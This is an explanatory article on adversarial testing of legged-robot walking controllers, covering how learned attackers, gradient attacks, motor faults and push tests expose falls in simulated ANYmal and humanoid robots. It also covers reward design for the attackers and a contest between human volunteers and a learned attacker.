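# Adversarial testing of legged robot controllers: what attacks in simulation reveal about failures on real hardware

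## How are walking robots trained in simulation, and what does it mean to attack their controllers?

A legged robot stays upright only while a computer keeps correcting its joints. Many research groups now use a neural network for this. They train it in a physics simulator, where falls do no damage, and then copy it to the robot. The trained network, called a policy, turns sensor readings and commands into target angles for the joints many times a second. Adversarial testing looks for conditions that make the robot fall while the policy is controlling it. A second program called the attacker, usually also a trained network, disturbs the simulated robot within limits that the engineers set.

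In a central experiment in this field, Shi, Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained attackers against two policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs roughly 50 kilograms and has three motorised joints in each leg. They then tried an attack on the robot itself. They presented the study, *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, at the 2024 Robotics: Science and Systems conference.

### From sensor readings to torque

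A walking controller runs in a loop, and on ANYmal the policy runs 50 times a second. Encoders measure the angle of every joint, and an inertial measurement unit in the body measures rotation and acceleration. Software called the state estimator infers the body's lean and its speed over the ground, because neither instrument measures them directly. The estimator commonly assumes that a foot on the ground stays where it is, so its errors grow when the foot slips.

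The policy then receives these estimates, the joint angles and speeds, its own previous output, and a command from the operator or a navigation program that sets forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. Orientation often arrives as a gravity vector, which is the direction of "down" relative to the robot's body. No other input measures tilt directly. If the estimator is wrong by three degrees, the horizontal part of the vector is off by about 0.05. Shi and colleagues compared the estimates with motion capture and recorded errors that peaked at almost three degrees while the robot crossed a flat indoor floor.

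The output is a target angle for each of the twelve joints. A much simpler rule, the proportional-derivative (PD) law, converts each target into a torque. Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025), in *Towards bridging the gap*, write it as

$$\tau = P\,(a + q_0 - q) - D\,\dot{q}$$

Here τ is the joint's torque, q is its measured angle and q̇ is its measured speed. The policy's output a is an offset from q₀, the joint's angle in a default standing posture, so the target angle is a + q₀. The first term pulls the joint towards its target like a spring of stiffness P. The second term resists the joint's motion with strength D. For ANYmal, Bjelonic and colleagues set P to 85 newton-metres per radian and D to 0.6 newton-metre-seconds per radian. If a joint lags its target by 0.1 radian (about six degrees) and moves towards it at 1 radian per second, the torque is 8.5 − 0.6 = 7.9 newton-metres, out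 of a maximum of 89.

This inner loop runs faster than the policy. On the ETH robots it runs at 400 hertz, so it updates the torques eight times for each decision of a 50-hertz policy. The motors also respond late, with a fitted delay on ANYmal of 7.5 milliseconds, more than a third of a policy cycle. Newer humanoid work keeps the same arrangement with small changes. *ZEST* (2026), a method for athletic movements, adds the policy's output to a reference motion instead of a fixed posture, and derives the two gains from each joint's inertia so that the joint settles without overshooting.

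A wrong orientation estimate, an awkward command, a shove that no sensor registers, and a weak motor can each disrupt this loop at a different point. The attack space is the list of quantities the attacker may alter and the limits on each.

### Training by reward

Nobody writes the policy's rules by hand. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical score (the reward) after each one, and adjusts the network so that actions with good consequences become more likely. Training maximises the expected value of

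$$\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r_t$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number slightly below one, makes later rewards count for less. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used 0.99. At fifty steps a second, a reward two seconds away then counts for 37 per cent of an immediate one.

Their reward has nine terms. The leading term is exp(−‖v* − v‖²/0.25), where v* is the commanded horizontal velocity and v is the actual one. Matching the command exactly scores 1, and an error of half a metre per second scores 0.37. Other terms penalise bouncing, high torques and collisions at the knees and shanks, and one encourages longer steps. No term directly penalises falling, but when the body hits the ground the simulator resets the robot, and the policy loses the reward it would have collected afterwards. A policy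 trained this way mostly learns to follow velocity commands, and it learns to stay upright as a means to that.

Simulation can give a controller months of walking practice. Rudin and colleagues simulated 4,096 ANYmals at once on one graphics card and updated the network 1,500 times in under twenty minutes. That comes to about 147 million control steps, or 34 days of walking. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) describes the same number of parallel robots and again a 50-hertz policy with twelve joint targets, but 20,000 updates. That comes to nearly two billion control steps, or about fifteen months of walking.

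Simulation is simpler than the real world, and a policy trained in it can come to depend on its peculiarities. To guard against this, engineers usually apply domain randomisation, which means varying the physics, noise and pushes at random during training. Rudin and colleagues gave each simulated robot a friction coefficient between 0.5 and 1.25. They also added noise to its readings and pushed its body every ten seconds, changing its speed by up to one metre per second along each horizontal axis.

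Randomising the simulation during training is still standard practice. Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues (2026), in *AGILE*, a humanoid training system from the chipmaker NVIDIA, randomise masses, contact properties and motor delays, and add pushes and sensor noise. In a rival approach, Bjelonic and colleagues hang the robot up, swing its legs for about twenty seconds and fit the simulator's joint model to the recording. They then train without randomising the robot's own dynamics, but still apply random pushes and vary the friction and terrain.

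### The sim-to-real gap

In one experiment, they trained an ANYmal policy without these precautions, using the robot's plain geometric and mass description with no motor model or randomised dynamics. On the physical robot, the policy failed within about three seconds of walking forward at a commanded one metre per second, and a safety crane caught the machine. Policies trained with a motor model and the same rewards walked. The faulty policy could still turn on the spot, so the mismatch between simulation and hardware showed only in some movements.

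Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, separate two things that often share a name. The reality gap is the difference between the simulated and the real environment. The performance gap is the difference in how well one given policy does in the two:

$$G = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|$$

with J the expected discounted reward of policy π. For a robot that may fall, the second is the more useful idea, and "sim-to-real gap" here means the differences between simulated and physical behaviour under the same policy. But J is an average. A policy can have a small performance gap and still go down, in one world or in both, under a sequence of events too rare to move the average.

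Sensors, like motors, contribute to the gap. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that many simulators add noise of a fixed spread to each reading, whereas real errors depend on the motion and persist from one moment to the next. *ECO* (2026), a method for humanoid walking, lists drift in the orientation estimate among the practical causes of trouble. To address this, it adds both noise and random constant biases in training, with the biases matched in size to those on the hardware.

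Errors in the simulator can also make a policy look better than it is. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) found that their simulated stairs had slightly sloping risers, and that the policy learned to use the slope, a skill that transferred poorly to real stairs. They rebuilt the simulated stairs from boxes. An attacker can exploit the same kind of flaw, so a fall in simulation doesn't by itself show that the real robot would fall.

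### What counts as a failure, and what counts as an attack

Shi and colleagues count two main events as failures: the robot falls over, or its base, which carries most of the weight and the sensors, hits something. Both normally end a training episode. The term can also cover anything else that would end a trial or damage the robot, such as a knee motor driven past its torque limit. Walking slowly or drifting off course is poor performance but does not count as a failure.

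The easiest way for engineers to look for failures is to add random noise. Rudin and colleagues added noise of up to 0.05 to each component of the gravity vector, which is about three degrees of tilt and as large as the worst estimator errors on the flat floor. But the noise is drawn independently at every step, so its sign changes often. The chance that 25 draws, half a second's worth, all have the same sign is about one in 17 million. Real estimator errors can keep the same sign for much longer than half a second.

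A fixed push test uses a force whose size and timing the engineer chooses beforehand, instead of noise. One test that Shi and colleagues used for comparison applies the largest permitted push in a random direction every two seconds, and another presses on the body for 0.2 seconds. Such tests are easy to repeat and to compare between robots. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues argue for scripted sequences of commands because random runs alone can hide faults that appear only under controlled conditions. But neither scripts nor fixed pushes adjust to what the robot is doing at the time.

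During an attack, the attacker reads the robot's state at each step and uses it to choose the next disturbance. It can hold a push while the robot shifts its weight, then reverse it just as a foot leaves the ground. Training rewards the attacker for making the robot fall.

Most of this research uses attacks to test a controller's reliability and does not assume that an intruder has broken into the robot's software. The disturbances represent problems that occur without an attacker: estimator errors, hazardous commands from a user, a stumble, a slip, an unexpected load. Shi and colleagues set the limits from field experience and exclude unrealistic disturbances, such as a force of 10,000 newtons on a 50-kilogram robot. They also exclude attacks on the joint encoders because modern encoders make negligible errors, although a saboteur with access to the software would have no reason to avoid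 them. The method can show that some sequence of disturbances within the limits ends in a fall, but not how often that sequence would occur in the real world.

### The two ANYmal policies

The simpler of the two policies in the ETH study comes from the open-source training code of Rudin and colleagues. Rudin's version read 108 measurements of the surrounding ground, but Shi and colleagues trained theirs without terrain perception. Their policy takes in 48 numbers: three for the command, three for the gravity vector, six for the body's velocity and rotation, and twelve each for joint angles, joint speeds and previous targets. It has two hidden layers and no memory of earlier inputs. Shi and colleagues called it the didactic policy and chose it for its simplicity.

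The other is the perceptive policy of Miki and colleagues, which is far harder to attack. It takes in 341 numbers, of which 208 are heights of the ground at 52 points around each foot, read from a map that the robot rebuilds twenty times a second from lidar or depth cameras. Others record recent joint movements. The policy's output adjusts the stepping rhythm of each leg and adds a correction to each joint, and a geometric calculation turns the result into the usual twelve joint targets.

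The controller's training had two stages. A "teacher" policy first learned by reinforcement learning, using information that only a simulator can supply, such as exact terrain, friction and outside forces. A "student" policy with a memory then learned to reproduce the teacher's actions from the kind of data available on a real robot. The group corrupted the student's map of terrain heights with ordinary noise 60 per cent of the time, large offsets 30 per cent of the time, and noise heavy enough to make the map useless the remaining 10 per cent. The student learned to give the map less weight when it was unreliable. With its sensors covered, the physical robot still climbed and descended a short flight of steps.

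With this policy, ANYmal completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain loop in 78 minutes without falling. Team CERBERUS also used it in the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA in which robots explored tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces. Four ANYmals covered more than 1,700 metres there without a fall, and the team won. The team's own account, *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (2022), describes training with randomised mass, friction and outside forces, the same method as before. Newer ANYmal controllers have appeared since, including those of Bjelonic and colleagues, but few had a better claim to be robust when the ETH group attacked this one. Miki and colleagues, who developed the policy, warned that the robot might step off a narrow cliff because the policy treats ground the robot cannot see as continuous.

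Testers also cannot expect to find failures by blind search. Suppose an attacker can alter only the three velocity commands and the three angles of the orientation estimate. At fifty steps a second, it chooses 300 numbers every second. Even if each number could take only two values, one second would allow 2³⁰⁰ sequences, more than 10⁹⁰. Nearly all of them are harmless, and the few that matter may depend on small disturbances adding up over many steps before anything visible happens. If the tester records only whether the robot fell, a near-fall looks the same as a steady walk, so a thousand runs without a fall give no hint of where to look next.

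## How does an attacker learn a small disturbance that makes a simulated robot fall?

Shi and colleagues train the attacker by reinforcement learning, the method also used to train walking policies. The attacker loses points for every step until the robot falls, and gains points when the robot tilts, rocks or overloads its motors. Training can therefore improve an attack long before it causes its first fall, unlike a search that records only falls.

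The policy under attack stays fixed during this training. For the attacker, it is part of the environment, like friction. The attacker applies a disturbance and observes how the robot moves next. It doesn't need access to the policy's weights, and the controller doesn't have to be a neural network. In simulation, Shi's group also made a Unitree A1, a smaller four-legged robot, fall while it was run by a model predictive controller, which plans the robot's forces by repeatedly optimising a physical model.

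### Three places to disturb the robot

Against Miki's perceptive policy, the attacker can act at three points in the control loop. It can add an orientation error to the state estimator's output, choose the policy's velocity command, and imitate stumbles and slips by pushing on the feet with forces that the policy receives no sensor data about. Shi and colleagues capped the size of each disturbance and let it change by at most one tenth of that cap per 0.02-second control step.

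| Disturbance | Limit | Largest change per step | Equivalent rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in roll, pitch or yaw | ±3° | 0.3° | 15° per second |
| Forward or sideways command | ±0.5 m/s | 0.05 m/s | 2.5 m/s² |
| Turning command | ±0.5 rad/s | 0.05 rad/s | 2.5 rad/s² |
| Force at the feet | ±15 N | 1.5 N | 75 N per second |

These disturbances are modest. Fifteen newtons is about 3 per cent of a 50-kilogram robot's weight, and three degrees is about the estimator's measured peak error. The rate limit matters as much as the sizes. Without it, the attacker could command half a metre per second forwards and, one step later, half a metre per second backwards. No sensible operator or navigation program would request that acceleration of 50 metres per second squared.

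Within these limits, attackers that could use only one kind of disturbance (orientation errors, commands or foot forces) failed to make the robot fall. Attackers with any two of the three succeeded, as did one with all three, even though a larger attack space is harder to search. Shi's group points out that well-developed controllers also tend to fail in the field from several causes at once.

The attacker could time its disturbances to the stride, because it receives the policy's 13 numbers describing the stepping rhythm, but the comparison varied the kinds of disturbance and not their timing. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey of robot security, therefore goes further than the experiment when it cites the same result as proof that attackers can exploit the weak phases of a stride. False tilt readings have also caused falls on a humanoid in *Program-Level Adversarial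 Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), where attacking and defending programs adapt to each other.

### One attack, step by step

The attacker for the perceptive policy is an ordinary network with three hidden layers. It has the same inputs as the policy, including the terrain heights, and it acts equally often. Each 0.02-second step runs as follows:

1. The attacker reads the robot's current state and outputs a value for each disturbance.
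2. The simulator cuts these values back to the size and rate limits.
3. The policy receives the altered orientation and command, and outputs its joint targets as usual.
4. The simulator applies the foot forces and the motor torques and moves the robot forward in time.
5. The attacker receives its reward, and the episode ends if the robot has failed.

After many such steps, a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the attacker's network to make disturbances that led to higher scores more likely. PPO also limits how much each update can change the network.

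Suppose the attacker starts with no orientation error and increases the roll error as fast as the rules allow. The error is 0.3 degrees after one step, 1.5 degrees after five, and 3 degrees after ten, which takes 0.2 seconds. A swing from +3 to −3 degrees takes another 0.4 seconds. With a 3-degree error, the policy corrects a lean that does not exist if the robot is level. The same error hides a real lean of three degrees in the opposite direction.

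A single step of this ramp, a change of 0.3 degrees, moves the gravity vector by only about 0.005. That is a tenth of the largest random noise that Rudin and colleagues add to each of the vector's components in training. But the noise averages out over a few steps, while the attacker's error accumulates.

The group first tried the method on the simpler didactic policy, with pushes as the only disturbance. The simulated robot walked forward on flat ground at 0.4 metres per second. In this test, the attacker had two hidden layers and could push the body horizontally with up to 100 newtons along each axis, but sideways in only one direction. It made the robot fall in every trial. These pushes were much stronger than the 15-newton forces in the later attack on the perceptive policy. A 100-newton push would accelerate a free 50-kilogram mass at 2 metres per second squared.

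### What raises the attacker's score

Training looks for the network weights θ that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\left(-\mathbb{1}_{\text{alive}}+r_t^{\text{aux}}\right)\right]-\lambda\prod_i\|\theta_i\|_\infty$$

The term 1_alive equals one on every step that the robot survives, so the attacker loses one point on each of those steps. The discount factor γ has the same role as in training the policy. If γ is 0.99, the attacker loses 100 points in total when the robot never falls, 63 when it falls after two seconds, and 40 when it falls after one second. The attacker therefore scores best by making the robot fall quickly.

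On its own, this term scores a near-fall no better than a steady walk. The auxiliary reward distinguishes between them:

$$r_t^{\text{aux}} = c_{\text{orient}}\, g_z + c_{\text{shake}}\,(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2) + c_{\text{torque}}\sum_j \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\text{lim},j}}-1\right)$$

Here g_z is the vertical component of the gravity vector in the robot's body frame. It is −1 when the robot stands level, 0 when it lies on its side and +1 when it is upside down. The rotation speeds ω_x and ω_y measure how fast the body rolls and pitches. The last term includes only the part of each joint's torque τ_j that exceeds a soft limit τ_lim,j. The three coefficients c weight the terms.

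Shi and colleagues used coefficients of 0.1 for orientation, 0.05 for shaking and 5 for torque to produce falls. A 30-degree lean raises the attacker's score by only 0.013 per step, while rocking at 1 radian per second adds 0.05. A single joint at 20 per cent over its soft limit adds 1 point, which cancels the penalty for the robot staying up during that step. An attacker that could keep two joints at that level would therefore gain by keeping the robot on its feet. The trained attacker caused falls anyway, probably because a walking robot rarely sustains such overloads.

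### Why attackers jump between extremes

The last term of the objective, with the coefficient λ, discourages disturbances that flip between their positive and negative limits, a pattern engineers call bang-bang control. When Shi and colleagues trained an attacker without this term, it made the robot fall using such disturbances, but real estimator errors seldom alternate like that.

Control theory explains the habit. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, consider a system in which the action a, limited to values between −1 and 1, affects the rate of change of the state linearly. At each moment, the best action is the one that maximises

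$$k\,a - c(a)$$

where k measures how much a push in the positive direction would improve future reward, and c(a) is the cost of acting. If acting costs nothing, only k·a remains. Its maximum lies at +1 whenever k is positive and at −1 whenever k is negative, so a half-strength action is never best. If the cost is |a|, the best action is zero until k exceeds 1 in size, and then it jumps to the limit. With a squared cost, a², the best action is k/2 until it reaches a limit, so it can vary smoothly.

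Shi's objective does not penalize large disturbances, so it resembles the first case. The match is close for outside forces, which affect acceleration linearly, but looser for orientation errors, which pass through the policy's network before they affect the legs. Experiments still suggest that the tendency is general. On standard simulated tasks, Seyde and colleagues found that controllers free to choose any action often drifted to the extremes, and that controllers restricted to the two extremes did about as well on most tasks. Seyde's group tested four algorithms, including PPO, which Shi's group used.

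A squared cost would have smoothed the attacks, but it would also have discouraged large ones. The ETH group instead limited how sharply the attacker's output can respond to a change in its input. The relevant measure is the Lipschitz constant, the smallest number c for which

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le c\,\|x-y\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs x and y. Computing it exactly for a neural network is hard. Liu, Williams and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization*, describe an easy upper bound for networks with common activation functions: take the norm of each layer's weight matrix and multiply the norms together. For the infinity norm, one adds up the absolute values in each row of the matrix and keeps the largest sum. A layer with the rows (0.5, −1.5) and (1.0, 0.2) has row sums of 2.0 and 1.2, so its norm is 2.0.

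An attacker network with three hidden layers has four weight matrices. If each has a norm of 2, no output can change by more than 16 times the largest change in any input. If training reduces each norm to 1.5, the factor drops to about 5. The penalty λ∏‖θ_i‖_∞ encourages this reduction because it grows with the product of the norms. The robot's state mostly changes gradually between time steps, so limiting how strongly the attacker responds to those changes also makes its disturbances vary gradually. The disturbances can change more sharply when a foot lands, since joint speeds can then change abruptly.

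The penalty applies to the weights but not to each layer's constant offset, so the attacker can hold a three-degree error indefinitely without increasing the penalty, much like drift in a real state estimator. Penalising the weights also has an advantage over penalising sharp responses at sampled inputs. Liu and colleagues, who work on computer models of three-dimensional shapes, found that penalising sampled inputs smoothed the response at those points but pushed the abrupt changes into the gaps between them. Their weight-based bound holds at every input, although it often overstates how sharply a network can respond.

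With the penalty, the attack became smooth and still made the simulated robot fall. The earlier jumps were a by-product of the training objective.

### Why negating the walking reward fails

A simpler way to define the attacker's score is to reverse the sign of the policy's own reward, which makes the attack a zero-sum game. A lot of earlier research on adversarial training used this method. Shi and colleagues compared it with their own objective and with versions of that objective that each lacked one part.

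| Attacker's reward | Training rounds until the attack settled | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full objective | 240 | Yes |
| Negated walking reward | 320 | No |
| No penalty for survival | 280 | No |
| No orientation or shaking terms | 650 | Yes |
| No torque term | 720 | Yes |

The negated reward failed because a fall ends the episode. The policy then collects no more rewards or penalties, so the attacker's score stops growing. A robot that stays up but walks badly can keep collecting penalties, each of which raises the attacker's score.

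The reward of Rudin and colleagues shows how this can happen. Suppose the attacker drags the robot 1 metre per second off its commanded velocity. The main tracking term, worth up to 1, drops to 0.02. Suppose the body also bobs at 0.3 metres per second, which subtracts 0.36, and all twelve joints work at 40 newton-metres, which subtracts 0.38. Even if the robot turns exactly as commanded and receives the full 0.5 for it, these terms add up to about −0.2. An attacker trained on the reward with its sign reversed therefore gains about 0.2 for as long as this continues, and a fall would end that gain. Shi's group found that attackers trained this way produced poor velocity tracking and high torques, but no falls.

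Removing the survival penalty failed for a similar reason. The attacker could then score points by shaking the robot and straining its motors, with no penalty for leaving it standing. The other two versions still caused falls but needed about three times as many training rounds as the full objective. The survival penalty therefore directs the attacker toward causing falls, and the auxiliary terms speed up the search. The table gives only one figure for each version, so the small difference between 650 and 720 rounds may be due to chance.

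### Aiming at other failures

Each training run tends to settle on one way of making the robot fail, although the policy may have many weaknesses. Restarting from different random weights may reveal another, but the engineers cannot choose which. Shi and colleagues found that they could steer the attacker by changing the coefficients of the auxiliary reward. In these tests, the attacker altered only commands and orientation estimates.

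With all three auxiliary coefficients at zero and the survival penalty still at one, the attacker learned to make the robot's body hit one of its front legs. A body collision ends an episode just as a fall does, and without a reward for tilting or shaking, nothing in the reward favoured a fall. With the torque coefficient raised to 20 and the other two at zero, the attacker made the robot land on a single foot with its legs in an awkward position, which drove a knee motor past its torque limit. A test that counted only falls would miss both failures, either of which could damage a real robot.

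Shi's group lists as a limitation that someone still has to think of each kind of failure before writing a reward for it, so the resulting set may be incomplete. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) builds variety into the search. A quality-diversity algorithm keeps a collection of solutions that are both effective and different from one another, in this case terrains that expose different weaknesses in simulated two-legged and four-legged robots.

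### Fixed faults in the motors

An attacker need not react to the robot at all. Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022), in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, multiply the torque signal of each joint by a factor that stays the same for the whole walk:

$$a'_{i,t} = (1+\delta_i)\,a_{i,t},\qquad |\delta_i|\le\varepsilon$$

If ε is 0.3, each motor delivers between 70 and 130 per cent of the requested torque. This represents a worn motor or an error in the motor model. The search is also far smaller, because the attacker chooses one number per joint instead of several numbers at every step.

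They tested two standard simulated robots, a four-legged "Ant" with eight joints and a "Humanoid" with seventeen. They scored each set of factors by the robot's average total reward over 100 simulated walks and searched for the set with the lowest score. The best of their three search methods was differential evolution. It keeps a population of candidate sets and forms a new candidate by adding the difference between two of them to the best one so far. It then mixes the new candidate with an existing one, and the mixture replaces the existing one if it gives the robot an equal or lower reward.

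Changes of 30 per cent or more cut the Ant's reward sharply. The strongest attack mainly disturbed three of its four legs, and the Ant tended to fall. The Humanoid's reward hardly changed, even with changes of 50 per cent. Otomo and colleagues suggest that the Humanoid learned to avoid falling because it fell so often in training, or that its motors have less influence on its gait because it has fewer feet on the ground.

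Part of the Ant's lost reward may come from a larger torque penalty rather than worse walking. The reward subtracts half the sum of the squares of the altered torque signals, so raising every signal by half multiplies the penalty by 2.25 even if the gait stays the same. Shi and colleagues object that extreme torque faults are uncommon in practice and that the Ant is a simplified model with no physical counterpart. Fixed factors also cannot represent an estimator error that grows while the robot shifts its weight.

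### Attacks that use the policy's gradients

A tester who has the policy's weights can calculate which small changes to its inputs would alter its output the most. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks*, combine this calculation with reinforcement learning. Their method, AGMR, computes the disturbance η from the state s as

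$$\eta = \varepsilon\, M_{\text{soft}}(s)\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_s J),\qquad M_{\text{soft}} = \beta M + (1-\beta)(1-M)$$

The gradient ∇_s J gives the direction to push each input so that the policy's action moves away from its normal one. A trained network produces a mask M that marks each input as critical (1) or not (0). Critical inputs receive a share β of the permitted disturbance ε, and the others receive 1 − β. The mask matters because the input with the steepest gradient at one moment may not be the one that does the most harm over the following seconds.

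The method adjusts β automatically by comparing the gradients of the critical inputs with those of the other inputs. The printed formula applies a sigmoid function to a ratio between zero and one, so β always lies between 0.5 and 0.73, and the other inputs always receive at least 27 per cent of the permitted disturbance. This contradicts the paper's statement that β approaches one when the critical inputs dominate.

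The tests used a simulated ANYmal running at about 3.7 metres per second, with ten runs of up to four seconds on each terrain. AGMR caused four falls on flat ground, three on hills and three among obstacles. Two older gradient methods also caused four falls on flat ground, and a third older method matched AGMR's three on hills. Ten runs are too few to rank methods that differ by one or two falls. AGMR's advantage was clearer in speed, which it reduced to an average of 2.2 metres per second on flat ground, compared with 2.9 for the strongest competing method.

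AGMR causes falls with the same negated policy reward that failed for Shi's group, probably because the underlying rewards differ. The policy in AGMR earns 0.3 points for each metre per second of forward speed and loses a little for high torques. It nets about 0.98 points per step in undisturbed running, and at the same torques its net reward would stay positive at any speed above roughly half a metre per second. A fall takes away this large positive reward, so the negated reward favours falls. Otomo's objective also favours falls, since the Ant earns one point for every step it survives.

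AGMR is less convincing as a model of real faults. It can disturb all 34 inputs, including the joint angles and speeds, which Shi's group excluded as unrealistic. The sign function also lets each error flip between positive and negative from one step to the next, with no rate limit or smoothness penalty to prevent it.

### A price for every attacked step

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, train an attacker that also decides when to act. Its target is a policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints. At each step t the attacker chooses its disturbances and a switch b_t, which is 1 if it applies them and 0 if it leaves the robot alone. The original problem sets a budget of at most N_a attacked steps per episode:

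$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} R^{\text{adv}}_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{t} b_t\le N_a$$

Here R^adv_t is the attacker's reward at step t.

A hard limit of this kind is awkward for reinforcement learning, so training replaces it with a price λ for each attacked step:

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\big(R^{\text{adv}}_t-\lambda\, b_t\big)\Big]$$

This λ is separate from the smoothness coefficient in Shi's objective. An attack on a given step is worthwhile only if it raises the expected reward by more than λ. The reward itself resembles Shi's:

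$$R^{\text{adv}} = c_1\mathbb{1}_{\text{fall}} + c_2(\theta_r^2+\theta_p^2) + c_3(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2) + c_4 v_z^2$$

The terms stand for a fall, the body's roll and pitch angles, its roll and pitch speeds, and its vertical speed. Training also rewards the attacker for lowering the policy's own expected reward, which keeps part of the zero-sum idea while adding an explicit bonus for falls. Training does not discount future rewards, so the attacker gets the same bonus for a late fall as for an early one and can wait for a vulnerable moment without penalty.

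In one simulated run, the attacker left the robot alone on flat ground, then intervened for a few steps as the robot approached a staircase, and the robot fell. On average, the attacker intervened on a larger share of steps on difficult terrain than on easy terrain, and on a larger share during dancing than during simple walking.

The penalty for attacking, λ, has to suit the task. Zhang, Cao and colleagues varied it from 0.001 to 10 and trained a whole-body policy against each resulting attacker. Raising the penalty always reduced the number of attacks, but the policy performed best at a penalty of about 0.1. With lower penalties, attackers wasted disturbances on moments when the robot was stable and made the policy overcautious. With higher penalties, they attacked too rarely for the policy to learn much.

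The attack space is much wider than Shi's, covering the sensor readings, the terrain heights, the policy's outputs, the stiffness and damping of the joints, and the motor torques. The attacker also receives information that only a simulator can supply. It has the same Lipschitz penalty as Shi's attacker, but the penalty cannot smooth the switch b_t, so the whole disturbance appears in a single step when b_t goes from 0 to 1. The penalty for attacking is also the same whether the disturbance is weak or strong, so an attacker that has decided to act gains nothing by keeping the disturbance weak. In *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, Long and colleagues (2024) do take strength into account. They train a policy together with a network that pushes the robot, and they bound the ratio between the policy's cost and the intensity of the pushes.

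## What do learned attacks find that random pushes and human testers miss?

Shi and colleagues also ran four ordinary push tests against the simple didactic policy. The walking conditions and force limits matched those of the learned attack that had made the robot fall in every trial. One test applied a constant random push. Another applied a new random push every two seconds, and a third did the same but always at full strength. The last applied a random push for 0.2 seconds. None of the four tests made the robot fall in 1,000 trials.

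A thousand trials without a fall are good evidence that such pushes rarely topple this policy. If they toppled it in 0.3 per cent of trials, there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing no falls in 1,000. But the attacker, unlike the push tests, received the robot's state at every step and could change its push 50 times a second instead of once every two seconds. Because the comparison changes both at once, it cannot show how much each contributes.

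### The moment of the push

A push test on a simulated humanoid in *Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) suggests that timing matters a great deal. The test reset a batch of robots together, waited a fixed time and then pushed them all. Because a gait repeats, the push reached every robot at the same point in its stride. A push that changed the body's speed by 0.5 metres per second toppled 88 per cent of the robots, while one four times as strong from the same side toppled only 50 per cent.

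Bora then spread the pushes at random over one second, which is longer than one step cycle, and the odd ranking disappeared. Averaged over four directions, the 0.5 metre-per-second push now toppled 3 per cent of walking robots and the 2.0 metre-per-second push toppled 47 per cent. Adding more robots to the first test would not have helped, because they would all have been pushed at the same point in the step cycle.

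The random timing is clearly better for an ordinary test. But an average of 3 per cent can hide a short part of the stride in which a weak push topples most robots. An attacker that reads the robot's state can wait for that moment, which a random push hits only by luck.

Tests can also miss weaknesses that depend on the direction and rhythm of the pushes. In *On Safety Testing, Validation, and Characterization with Scenario-Sampling* (2022), Weng, Castillo and colleagues pushed a simulated two-legged robot every two seconds with 40 newtons along its walking direction and 25 newtons from one side. The robot survived 100 trials with the sideways push from its left, but fell in 5 of 10 trials with the push from its right. Weng's group traced such asymmetries to the robot's walk, which drifted sideways by less than five centimetres in ten seconds.

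Another of their tests switched the speed command back and forth between the fastest and slowest speeds the robot could follow. Cassie, a two-legged robot under a neural-network controller, followed slow switching and hardly reacted to fast switching, but fell at frequencies in between. A test at a single frequency could easily miss that range.

Fixed pushes are still common. *ADP* (2026), which presents a humanoid training method, reports the largest push at which the robot's success rate, averaged over four directions, stays above 80 per cent. A robot that never fell when pushed in three of those directions could meet that standard with a success rate of only 21 per cent in the fourth. Bora found a similar error in one of his own test programs, which reported the largest push that the robot survived in any direction, while pushes from another direction toppled 38 per cent of the robots.

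Guided search also has an advantage when timing doesn't matter. When Otomo and colleagues looked for harmful fixed motor faults, differential evolution did better than random search.

### A contest with 100 volunteers

*Beyond the Control Equations* (2026) examined 141 public repositories of robot control software and found evidence of testing in 90. Most projects that tested in simulation relied on manual runs and judged the robot's behaviour by eye. Only one repository supplied predefined scenarios for repeated tests. Because developers often test by watching the robot, comparing learned attacks with human testers is of practical interest.

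Shi's group asked 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to make the simulated ANYmal fall. Each volunteer had five minutes after learning the controls. The robot again ran the didactic policy and walked forward on flat ground at the same speed. The volunteers could use joysticks to push its body with up to 100 newtons along each axis and to override its sideways and turning commands, up to 0.5 metres per second and 0.5 radians per second.

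Three of the 100 succeeded. The group compared them with a learned attacker on how long the robot stayed up and how fast it rolled as it fell.

| Tester | Average survival time of the robot (s) | Average roll rate in the fall (rad/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner 1 | 4.0 | 1.77 |
| Winner 2 | 5.8 | 1.53 |
| Winner 3 | 11.5 | 2.80 |
| Learned attacker | 1.38 | 5.04 |

To make the contest fairer, the group let the attacker change its output only five times a second, because people cannot move joysticks much faster. The group also withheld the joint angles and speeds, which a person can only estimate from the screen. At five changes a second, 1.38 seconds allows about seven decisions, so the attacker evidently doesn't need to act 50 times a second. This only partly answers the doubt about the push tests, because this attacker could alter commands as well as push.

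The volunteers still had the harder task, because they had to control four quantities at once, in real time, on a system they had just met. The attacker had been trained beforehand, and simulation makes training fast. With 4,096 robots in parallel, the number in Rudin's training setup, a simulator collects five minutes of walking in four control steps. An engineer testing a real product could also slow the simulation down, replay a near-fall or write a script, which the volunteers could not do with a joystick.

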